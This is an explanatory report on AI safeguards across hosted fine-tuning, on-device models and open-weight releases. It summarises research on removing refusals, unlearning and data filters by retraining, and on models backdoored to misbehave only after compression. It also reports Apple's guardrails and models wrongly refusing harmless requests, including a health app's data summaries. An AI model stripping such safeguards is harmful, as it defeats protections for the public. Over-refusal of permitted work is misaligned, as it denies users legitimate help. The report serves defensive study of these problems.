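OpenAI's published timeline gives no reason for the wind-down. The only evidence here is second-hand: a customer's question in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suggests that the company had cited newer models' ability to follow instructions.

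Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes either one on January 5 will have nine days to use the result. OpenAI announced the date three months ahead, although it normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. *Deprecations* shows that OpenAI had already scheduled o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down in October 2026.

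The bank would keep its transcripts but not its trained model. It would have to repeat the training on another model, probably with another host, and then repeat all the tests.

One such host is Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that current customers could continue training those two models for longer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed what was available from Google and Amazon in November 2025. Either company may have changed what it offers since.

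| Host | Models that customers could fine-tune | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement and with approval | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for current customers | February 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | November 2025 |
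| Amazon | Of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku | November 2025 |

Google's list included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of an older and smaller model. This limits the damage if the checks fail, but the model is less useful to customers. Fine-tuning of OpenAI's models can continue after OpenAI's withdrawal, but Microsoft is left to screen the data and test the results.

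### Tinker and the downloadable result

Thinking Machines launched a different kind of service, Tinker, in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes its basic functions. One calculates how the model's weights should change based on a batch of examples, and another generates text from the current model. Users write the program that calls these functions (the training loop) and can choose their own measure of success, while Thinking Machines manages the chips. At launch, Tinker offered open-weight models ranging from small ones to Alibaba's large Qwen-235B-A22B.

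This freedom makes screening harder. A Tinker user does not have to submit a complete file before training begins, and each batch can depend on what the model has just produced, so the host would have to check batches as they arrive. Users who set their own training objective also have some of the control over training that one of the evasions in the work by Petrowitsch and colleagues required.

Under its terms, Thinking Machines may monitor customers' use and data, by automated or manual review, but doesn't have to. It can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer is creating a security risk or breaking its usage policy. Optional monitoring is a much weaker safeguard than a test that every model must pass before anyone can use it.

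The terms also let customers download certain open models along with their changes. As of January 2026, the terms excluded Thinking Machines' own models from this unless the company agreed otherwise in writing, but it has since published the weights of two, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Once a customer has downloaded a fine-tuned model, Thinking Machines can close the account but cannot filter, monitor or withdraw the copy. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) still applies to the weights it releases and to modified versions of them, but the company cannot see whether anyone follows the policy after a download.

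This loss of control matters much less for models that are already public than it would for a model whose weights nobody else could get. Anyone Tinker turned away could download the same public Qwen weights and train them on rented chips, with more effort but the same result. Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as one of the stages before it publishes a powerful model, with vetted defenders among the first to have access. The company would have to disable downloads during that stage, because a single customer who downloaded the weights would end the staged release early.

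## Models installed on phones, computers and other devices

A phone's maker can install a language model as part of the operating system, or the phone's owner can download an open-weight model and run it in an app. People often confuse the two because both work without an internet connection. But the maker of a built-in model still decides which version runs and which filters surround it, while the owner of a downloaded model can retrain it or remove its refusals.

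Apple's built-in models are an example of the first arrangement. In June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion parameters (individual weights), and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion. The larger model stays in flash storage, and the device loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that a request needs. Apps use the built-in model through Apple's Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools. An app sends a prompt and gets an answer without handling the weights.

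Both arrangements can occur in one app. Apple's *Foundation Models* explains that app makers can use the same framework to run an open-source model on the device. Someone who taps "summarise" may be unable to tell whose model wrote the summary.

### Filters that run on the phone

Apple runs its model with filters that it calls guardrails. According to WWDCNotes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, they check the app's instructions, the prompt and any requests to use other software, and then the model's response.

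These are serving-level safeguards, even though they run on the user's hardware. The owner of a machine can usually switch such filters off. A phone, however, checks system software for the phone maker's digital signature, which stops an ordinary user or app from swapping in an altered filter or model. Someone who breaks the phone's security might still be able to swap one in.

App makers may loosen the filters for some tasks. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer recommends a "permissive" setting to a developer whose news summariser kept failing. The setting turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising, where the sensitive material is already in the user's text. The model may still refuse, because the setting doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training.

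The permissive setting works only when the app asks for plain text. If an app asks for data in a fixed structure, such as a list of match results, the default filters apply. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complains that the name of Judd Trump, a professional snooker player, wrongly triggered these filters.

False alarms were common while Apple was first testing the framework. The filters blocked more than half of the prompts about camping from one developer in the guardrails thread, including some about purifying water. Another developer found that the filters blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed one about Gondor, a fictional country. The next test version fixed the problem with capitals.

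The Apple engineer asked developers to report prompts that the filters had wrongly blocked. A company that hosts its own model could look for such cases in its logs, but Apple depends on people reporting them.

### Adapters, which Apple has dropped

Until version 27 of Apple's operating systems, app makers could also adjust the model's behaviour by using LoRA to train an adapter, a small set of add-on weights. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one, so the bank's 5,000 chat transcripts would have been just enough. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and Apple advises app makers to keep adapters on a server so that each phone can download the right one.

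Members of Apple's developer programme could train and test adapters without special permission, but they needed Apple's approval to release an app that used one. In its developer agreement, Apple (2025) also restricted adapters to purposes its acceptable-use rules allowed.

App makers trained their adapters on their own machines, so Apple could not screen the training data the way OpenAI does for hosted fine-tuning. Apple told app makers to evaluate their adapters for safety, which was good advice because even LoRA training on harmless data can weaken refusals. Apple's filters work outside the model's weights, so they would presumably still have caught some of the resulting harmful answers.

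Apple's training toolkit included a copy of the base model, so any programme member who accepted the toolkit's terms could get the weights of a supposedly locked model. A member could have trained away the model's refusals on a Linux machine, but could not have replaced the built-in model on other people's iPhones with the altered version.

An adapter works with only one version of the base model, because its weights are corrections to that version's weights. App makers therefore had to retrain and retest their adapters each time Apple changed the model. A licence clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* required them to keep their adapters compatible with the current model.

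They can no longer do so with version 27. The last toolkit does not work with it, and someone apparently on Apple's staff confirmed in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that Apple has stopped supporting adapters, but gave no reason.

Apps can no longer change the built-in model's weights, which makes Apple's own test results more useful. But an app maker that needs a specialised model may switch to an open-weight one, over which Apple has much less control. Apple's guardrail setting belongs to its own model, so the app maker would probably have to supply the filters too.

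### The built-in models on Android and Windows

Google and Microsoft use a similar design. Android apps reach Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model, through a system service called AICore. Microsoft's equivalent of Gemini Nano is Phi Silica, which runs on Windows PCs with a dedicated AI chip. The Google and Microsoft columns below describe the companies' 2025 rules, which may have changed since.

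| | Apple's built-in model, 2026 | Gemini Nano, 2025 | Phi Silica, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What app makers may loosen | Filters on plain-text tasks such as summaries | Google sets the filters | Severity limits for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm |
| Adapters | None from version 27 | Google's own, for features such as summarising | App makers' own, as a preview |
| Permission | Needed to ship an adapter with version 26 | No app makers' adapters to approve | Needed to use the model in a released app |
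| How a new model arrives | System update | Through AICore | Windows Update |

Microsoft gave app makers the most freedom to change the model's behaviour, but it controlled which apps could use the model. Adapters for Phi Silica have the same weakness as Apple's did, because they are also made for one specific set of frozen weights.

Google's tools for app makers did not work on phones with an unlocked bootloader, where the owner had turned off the check on which operating system the phone starts. This restriction makes tampering harder but also excludes people who install their own version of Android for harmless reasons.

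### What Google contributed to Apple's models

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). This could have meant that Apple would run Gemini under the Apple name.

In June, Apple's executives described a narrower arrangement. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as saying that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of its five new models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation with Google's consent. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Subramanya as calling the models "distillation-based",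 but that phrase is MacRumors' summary of his remarks.

The arrangement is therefore real, and Apple appears to control nearly every stage:

| Stage | Apple's part | Google's part |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Chooses public, licensed and synthetic data | Gemini's outputs |
| Pretraining | Directs the training | Designs the TPU chips that Apple used |
| Post-training | Trains the models' behaviour, including how they handle sensitive subjects | Gemini's outputs help refine four of the models |
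| Compression and filters | Does both | None reported |
| Running the on-device models | Supplies the software that runs them | None reported |
| Running AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the largest server model | Extends its private cloud system to the rented machines | Hosts the Nvidia chips in its cloud |
| Updates | Decides what to ship and when | None reported |

In its announcement, Apple says all five models share a "common initial foundation" but does not specify whether any Gemini weights went into it. Federighi's denial covers only models that Google deploys to customers, so it does not rule out the use of an unreleased model, though Apple's account of its own pretraining makes that less likely.

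Google's safety tests of Gemini do not cover Apple's models, because copying a model's answers does not reliably copy its refusals. Apple has to provide its own alignment guarantee. Its announcement describes safety training in several languages and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) with help from native speakers. Apple reports that its graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts, and the predecessor's on 23.3%. It gives no comparable figures for harmful answers or wrongful refusals.

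### Repair by system update

Apple fixes or improves the built-in model by releasing a new version in a system update. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Updates can also change the filters. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* records that the February 2026 release included filters meant to block harmless content less often.

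Repairing a model on a device is slower than repairing one on a server. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight, whereas Apple has to prepare an update and then wait for each owner to install it. A phone keeps its old model if it stays offline or is too old to run the new operating system.

App makers have to support all these versions at once, and an app cannot keep using the old model once its user updates the phone. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises them to record the old model's answers before an update, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme. It also suggests keeping prompts on a server. If the bank's app started giving bad loan advice after an update, the bank could change its prompt on the server the same day without waiting for Apple. But the new prompt would not reach offline phones, and the model might not follow it reliably.

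A new version can also introduce faults. Developers complain in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* that refusals became frequent after the release that was supposed to reduce false alarms. One found that about 80% of refused requests succeeded when retried with a slightly different randomness setting.

In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, a developer describes a health app that summarised users' own glucose and menstrual-cycle data. The app had worked since early 2026, but on a test version of system 27 the model refused every prompt. The permissive setting did not help, because the filter was already letting the prompts through and the model itself was refusing. An app maker can loosen the filter but cannot retrain the model without adapters.

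Watching for new model versions may not be enough to catch such changes. A developer reports in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that a published app began to hit filter errors around the release of version 26.5, for which Apple lists no new model. Apple may have changed the filters without changing the model, though one developer's report cannot establish the cause.

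Apple can also reject an app from the App Store or remove it. It has less influence over what people do on their own Macs. Simon (2026) explains in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that any script on macOS 27 can call the built-in model with a short command. The terms for that command-line tool forbid programmatic use of Apple's models except where Apple expressly permits it. The terms are unclear enough that a developer asked in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?* whether his planned app would comply.

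Mac owners have also lost an easy way to refuse the models. MacRumors reports that in macOS 27 Apple removed the switch that disabled all of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. An independent tool called RemoveMacAI disables the features, deletes the models and stops the Mac from downloading them again.

### Making the weights small enough

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 GB if each weight uses 16 bits, which is a large share of a phone's working memory. Quantisation reduces this by storing the weights at lower precision. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight $w$ with

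$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the gap between permitted values. If the gap is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Four bits allow 16 different values, while two bits allow only four.

Apple used 2-bit weights for the on-device model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). At that precision, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB. Apple trained the model with the rounding already in place, so the other weights could adjust to the errors. This method is called quantisation-aware training, and Apple used it again for the 2026 models.

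Rounding a model's weights changes its behaviour as well as its size. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed versions of 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. The 4-bit versions were about as trustworthy as the originals, but the 3-bit versions were significantly worse. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the full loss of trustworthiness.

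Those models were compressed after training, so the results do not show that Apple's 2-bit model was unsafe. But the results are a good reason to test the compressed model itself, since that is the one people use. Apple did not say in its announcement whether its red teaming covered the compressed versions.

An open-weight model that the owner installs carries a further risk because a stranger may have prepared the file. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved well at full precision but badly when compressed into GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. They trained the bad behaviour into a model, worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and then trained the good behaviour back within those limits. The compressed versions wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision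 versions, so testing only the original file would have missed the problem. With a built-in model, the maker compresses it and signs the result, so the user has to trust only the maker.

### Privacy and oversight

The health app's users have good reason to want a model on their own phones, because their glucose and menstrual data can stay there and no AI company holds a log of it that could leak or that a court could demand.

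Apple has chosen not to keep such logs even on its servers. When a request is too hard for the phone, Apple's software can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple says never stores users' data or shows it to anyone, including Apple. *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (Hornberger and Li, 2026) adds that independent researchers can verify these claims.

This prevents Apple from looking for patterns of misuse across requests. That is probably a modest loss for the on-device models, because they are small and a serious attacker could download a more capable open-weight model. Faults that cause no obvious errors are a bigger concern, because Apple has to rely on complaints from users and app makers to find them.

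Apple could learn more without reading everyone's prompts if phones counted how often each filter intervenes and, with the owner's permission, sent only the totals. Apple also seems to be preparing to ask some users for much more data. MacRumors found that a test version of Apple TV software contained a switch that would let Apple collect people's text and audio interactions with Siri to help improve its models. Apple had said in June that it did not train its foundation models on user interactions, so it would have to qualify that statement if it used this data for training. People who misuse the model are unlikely to volunteer their conversations.

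Outside researchers can make up for some of the missing oversight. They can test a model on their own Macs with thousands of harmful requests, without sending any of them to Apple or risking the loss of an account. Examining the weights is harder, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. Simon therefore studied the model by measuring its file reads, memory use, power use and answers.

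## Safeguards that stay in published weights

Anyone who downloads published weights chooses the program that runs them, and needs almost no technical skill to leave out the developer's filters and system prompt. Published weights have no equivalent of the signature checks that protect the filters on Apple's phones.

Some developers publish filter models alongside their main ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A bank running its own open-weight assistant would have good reason to use one, but a fraudster would not. Casper and colleagues leave such tools out of their list of open-weight safeguards because users can easily disable them.

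Trained refusals stay in the published weights, but they depend largely on the first few words of the model's answer, and a little retraining removes them. To restrain a hostile user for longer, the developer has to, before publication, limit what the model knows or how easily it can learn.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and one with unfiltered data. They wanted the filtered models to know little of the science relevant to biological weapons without losing other knowledge or abilities.

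A language model first read scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and listed their technical terms. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept the documents with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small classifier checked the rest and rejected those that seemed too likely to contain unwanted material. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain these terms, such as a biology lesson that mentions pathogens.

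The team also tested a strong filter that didn't use the classifier. It removed every document with two listed terms, 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The weak filter worked the same way in that part, but used the classifier in the final part, when the model learns from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection.

Using both stages throughout took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. Generating synthetic examples to train the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%, so a developer that reused the classifier would need less computation.

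For comparison, the team protected copies of the unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team then tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second format, the model rated each answer without being shown the others.

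| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests. Filtering caused little or no loss of ordinary ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, and may be due more to the science documents the team added than to those it removed. These models were not strong even for their size, though, and a more capable one might lose more.

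### How long the ignorance lasted

The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject by retraining them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of examples. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking. That result matters to an honest user like the bank, which would not want to restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

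O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already has suitable text could undo the filter with less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien's team thinks that finding good text may be the main obstacle, and notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would not need the tests, so that figure probably overstates the obstacle.

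Filtering also fails when the information is in the prompt. One test used 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. Models with Circuit Breaking failed even when they could read it, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

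This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it. But many models now search the web themselves, so the user may not have to find the passage. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and this may also be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be a poorer assistant. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

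O'Brien's team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. It had another model rewrite the scientific papers with errors and mixed these versions into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

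### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, using filters built for GPT-4o that particularly targeted hazardous biological knowledge. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini not to refuse requests, then compared them. o4-mini is a closed model with similar general abilities, and OpenAI had not cut its biology data in this way. gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

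The obvious explanation is that the remaining half is still a lot. The team describes this reduction as the difference between the two models, so comparing them provides little evidence about what complete removal would have done.

Research on much simpler skills suggests how large the difference between halving and removing might be. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on only a share $f$ of the examples that show how to respond to check. They found that a model's odds of choosing a legal reply fell by roughly this factor:

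$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the data, relative to the skill's own examples. In their better models, $\tau$ was about 0.015. Keeping half of the examples would then roughly halve the odds of a legal reply, while keeping none would divide them by almost 70. These figures come from chess and may not hold for biology, and the formula fitted several other skills only after adjustment. Still, removing only half of the examples looks like a very weak treatment.

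Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of a filter matter a lot, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data their filters remove. The kind of test may matter too. *Deep Ignorance* measured how well small models recalled facts, whereas OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task where general reasoning can help.

Wallace and colleagues also draw the more reassuring conclusion that if removing the biology data reduced the model's capability only a little, an attacker who restored it might not gain much. That is plausible, but it means the filtering gave little protection.

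### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, because a model can't easily work out a laboratory result missing from its training data. It works less well against toxicity and willingness to help with crimes, which require no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that filtered out toxic and harmful text. After safety training, those teams' models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on such text.

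One explanation for that result is that a model must recognise harmful material to refuse it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found no such problem when they filtered out knowledge of a subject. They removed medicine from their training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

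Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because so much of it is ordinary programming knowledge. A model that learns to find and repair a memory error has learned most of what it needs to exploit one. A developer could remove collections of malicious programs, but removing everything that teaches a model to read code closely would ruin its ability to program. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to hack without harming defensive work.

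Even a whole programming language can be restored to a model with relatively little training text. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the language Rust from the training text of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they returned the material, the model caught up with a small fraction of the Rust text that training from scratch would have required, presumably because it had already learned most of what it needed from other languages.

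### Better filters and larger models

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, so that a model could learn from the rest of a document without learning to predict its medical words. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

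Filtering is easier to undo than a factor of 7,000 suggests, because an attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned the language and many neighbouring subjects. Marosi and Antal report that Rathi and Radford's filtered models recovered their lost performance with retraining equal to less than 0.2% of their pretraining tokens. In Marosi and Antal's own chess experiments, relearning a withheld skill took at most 0.78% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch, or up to 7.5% with a preparatory phase included. Relearning took less training as the models improved at everything else.

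Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, for example, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters and found a different trend. Larger models lost more ability on viral proteins, and restoring it took a larger share of their original training. The most expensive recovery still cost only about $80, given access to the removed sequences.

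The evidence conflicts on whether relearning gets relatively harder or easier as models grow. No published experiment has settled the question using an open-weight model of the size that now worries governments.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The developer copies the model, retrains the copy on harmful examples as an attacker would, and measures how capable it becomes. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this many times alongside ordinary training. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

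$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,[\,H(a(\theta))\,]$$

where $L$ is the model's error on normal tasks, $a$ is a simulated attack, $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights after that attack, and $H$ is the harmful ability that results. A larger $\lambda$ gives resistance more weight relative to normal performance.

The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, but a real attacker can choose any other. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful defence more strictly. No attack in a stated class may raise forbidden ability above a set limit while leaving the model useful, and the defence may reduce normal performance by only a set amount. An attack that wrecks the model does not count as successful, which is reasonable because a wrecked model gives the attacker little beyond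 what their own data already contained.

Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that outside testers could usually undo them within several hundred retraining steps. Some safeguards lasted longer, but the models' general knowledge and fluency suffered badly. The safeguards fail partly because each method trains the model against only a narrow range of attacks.

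Defensive training also takes far more computation than ordinary training, roughly 50 times as much per step if each simulated attack takes 50 steps. O'Brien's team left out TAR, a prominent method of this kind, because it was computationally demanding and delicate, and because earlier tests had shown that it protected poorly against retraining and damaged the model's language.

The claims are difficult to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success, which *TamperBench* (2026) describes as a crisis of reproducible evaluation. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, none of the ten most downloaded open-weight language model families released that year mentioned tamper-resistant training in their documentation. Six mentioned some selection of training data for safety.

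### Unlearning, and blocking relearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. The simplest version raises the model's error on examples of that subject. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the subject towards a random direction while keeping other representations steady. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability late can apply unlearning in hours, without repeating pretraining.

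Retraining undoes unlearning more easily than filtering, though the two can look equally good at release. Circuit Breaking even beat the filters slightly on the multiple-choice biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of retraining steps have repeatedly been enough to reverse the best unlearning methods. Some unlearning methods also have side effects on related knowledge.

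Li and colleagues explain why good results at release can mislead. Unlearning changes a model's current answers, but a model that gives no dangerous answers may still learn them quickly when retrained. Retraining uses a gradient to set the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight, and two models that answer identically can have very different gradients.

Their method, Gradient Sealing, tries to make those adjustments small. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden subject and notes which internal units become more active. It then returns to the original model and pushes the inputs of those units far below zero. For such a unit, the gradient is proportional to

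$$\phi'(u)$$

where $u$ is the unit's input and $\phi'$ is the slope of its response. The slope is close to zero when $u$ is very negative, so retraining hardly changes the weights that feed the unit.

The team tested this on facts about invented authors, a stand-in for private information, using different facts for the defence and the attack. Among attacks that left the model useful, the highest score for reproducing the forbidden answers fell from 50.1% without the defence to 27.9% with it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest tested, the score barely changed, from 98.5% to 98.4%.

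Results on weapons-related biology look better. After 125 steps of retraining, a 7-billion-parameter model with Gradient Sealing scored 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. But these attacks stopped at 150 steps, while O'Brien's team continued theirs to 10,000. The seal is also partial. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average slope of the chosen units by about a quarter on forbidden material and by 11% on material the model was supposed to keep.

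Suppressing a subject during pretraining seems more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. For every 50 steps of ordinary training, they then used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone and 0.15 million for filtering followed by RMU.

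The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little loss of general performance. Knowledge of biology, which overlaps with medicine, declined more. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining, so the extra work would be negligible for a determined attacker.

A developer may also want to keep the dangerous knowledge for vetted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes directing what a model learns about a chosen subject into a particular group of weights, which the developer can erase before release. Unlabelled examples of that subject also tend to update the group, so the method may tolerate labelling mistakes that would weaken a filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses separate modules for several subjects, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. One training run can then produce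 a full version for a controlled service and a reduced version for publication. The developer must delete the restricted modules from the published file, because a user could turn back on any that were only switched off.

### Marks that help trace a model

Watermarks and fingerprints help people work out where a text or a model came from, but they do not stop a model from doing anything. For example, they can help people identify an open-weight model that another company is selling under a new name.

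Some watermarks slightly bias the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. The program that selects each word usually adds this bias, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Other watermarks are built into the weights. A developer may train the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning and merging with other models can make watermarks undetectable. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) also warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can remove labelling mechanisms built into weights.

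A fingerprint can also rely on similarities that nobody planted. Statistical tests can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether they were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping every relationship on a large download site would take millions of comparisons. The tests are also less reliable for models merged from several others and for models trained on another model's answers. Even a perfect match can identify only the original model and not the person who misused it.

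A developer might also use a cryptographic proof of training to show that it had left certain data out, so that a downstream party would not have to trust the developer's description of its filter. These proofs currently require far too much computation for large models.

### How much work removal takes

The methods that restrain a model can be put in a rough order, from the least effort to the most:

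| Safeguard | Effort to remove it in tests | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside filters and system prompts | Leaving them out | Applies to any published model |
| Trained refusals | About a hundred harmful examples | Llama-2-7B, tested in 2023 |
| Unlearning | Dozens of steps | Tests differ widely |
| Tamper-resistant training | Up to several hundred steps | Inventors claim much more than outsiders find |
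| Strict data filtering | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | 6.9 billion parameters; factual questions on biology |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | About 20 times as much text as filtering alone | About 1 billion parameters; medicine only |

The top of this ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens to attack its filter, while Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million to overcome theirs. Much of the gap probably comes from the use of different tests. A model can learn to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model partly by picking up the text's vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions. Suppression during pretraining ranks above filtering only on the basis of one team's comparison, which tested both in the same way.

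Gradient Sealing and separate modules can't be ranked with confidence. An attack on Gradient Sealing succeeded on the largest model tested, and the attacks on the smaller models were short. Separate modules aim for much the same thing as filtering, but they have been tested only on models with at most 5 billion parameters. Only the gpt-oss study of filtering covers a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and the milder treatment made little difference there.

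Data filtering is therefore only a partial exception to the rule that a safeguard needs someone to enforce it, and someone only has to undo the filtering once. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that sharing a single modified copy can give many users a model without its safeguards. A filter that takes $100 and some expertise to undo may stop a lone amateur, but not once a more capable group has uploaded its own version for the amateur to download.

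## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in one month, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned versions. The downloaded copies would keep working even if Z.ai deleted its own file.

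A developer that has waited too long can still publish the weights, but it cannot retract them once they are public. This is a good reason to test carefully before publication but a weaker reason never to publish, because delay also does harm, for example to a hospital that could have used the model to find security flaws in its own systems.

### The steps before publication

The developer first tests the model without the filters and system prompt that it uses on its own servers, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave those out.

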